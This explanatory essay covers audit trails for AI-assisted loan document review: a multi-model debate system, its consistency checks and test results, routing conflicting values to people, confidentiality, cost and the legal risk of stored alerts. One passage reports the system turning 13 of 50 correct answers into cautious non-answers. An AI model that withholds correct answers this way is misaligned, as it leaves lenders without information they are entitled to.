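*Conflicted Records* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system that stores disagreements as well as conclusions. One model argues for removing passages from a text and another argues for keeping them. Each writes its points as separate records with identifiers, and three more models vote on them. Ordinary code then checks that every accepted point has a matching instruction, and that the system hasn't agreed to remove one passage and keep a nearly identical one. The system quarantines results that fail these checks.

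On 36 questions from a test of disability stereotypes, 83.3% of results passed when the two models answered each other over several rounds, compared with 55.6% after a single round. The sample is small, but the stored records were enough to measure the difference without using another model.

Consistency again did not guarantee correctness. On 49 wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, every result passed the consistency checks, but only 61% of the rewritten answers matched the right one, and most of the rest were cautious non-answers. The system also turned 13 of 50 correct answers into non-answers, which would be a nuisance for a lender that needs to know its limit is $60 million.

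Loan teams probably don't need the debate. They could store every proposed value with its field, date and quotation, and use code to find conflicts. If one run proposes $50 million for 15 July and another proposes $60 million for the same date, the system should keep both values and send them to a person to decide. Keeping only the chosen value would hide the disagreement, which is the most useful warning.

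### How much to keep

Full records make mistakes easier to trace, but they also spread a borrower's confidential information. If every check saves its own copy of the agreement, the lender has 1,000 copies to protect after 1,000 checks. The lender can avoid this by storing each file once, with strict access controls, and putting its fingerprint, rather than a copy, in each record.

Torres and colleagues recommend giving the model only the evidence it needs and checking permissions before sending it any text. To check a credit limit, the model still needs the whole agreement, but it doesn't need irrelevant personal details.

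Different readers also need different parts of the record. A loan buyer may need the terms, quotations and amendments but not the bank's prompts or its notes on the reviewer. Ahn and Kim similarly keep the internal trail separate from the answer that readers see. Replacing a confidential amount with its fingerprint would offer little protection, because anyone could calculate the fingerprints of likely amounts and look for a match.

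Cost is a weaker objection. Running the three altered copies five times each takes 15 model calls, or about $1.20 at the 8 cents a question that Syntheia's researchers measured. Paying staff to read the results costs far more, so the tests make most sense for large or disputed drawings. Torres and colleagues similarly suggest using one or two altered versions for each of the riskiest or least certain money-laundering alerts.

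Legal risk is the strongest reason a bank might want to record less. Legal 500 points out that an automatic alert creates a dated record suggesting the lender may have known about a problem. If the system warned in July that the borrower was close to its debt limit and nobody responded until October, the alert could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Whether the alert legally counts as knowledge depends on the contract, the governing law and who saw it.

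It makes more sense to send fewer alerts, make someone responsible for each one, and record the response than to turn off the log. Without the log, a copy of the alert might still exist in an email or with the vendor, but the bank would have lost the evidence that someone reviewed it and had a good reason to wait.

The bank can still delete some material on a schedule. Records of how long an employee spent on each page, for example, are useful for managing reviewers but rarely for explaining a loan decision years later. The bank should keep the files, quotations, calculations and approvals for as long as someone could bring a claim, and it should stop all deletion once it expects a lawsuit. If it deletes a spare copy of a contract, it should keep the fingerprint so that it can later confirm that a copy from the administrative agent is the same file.
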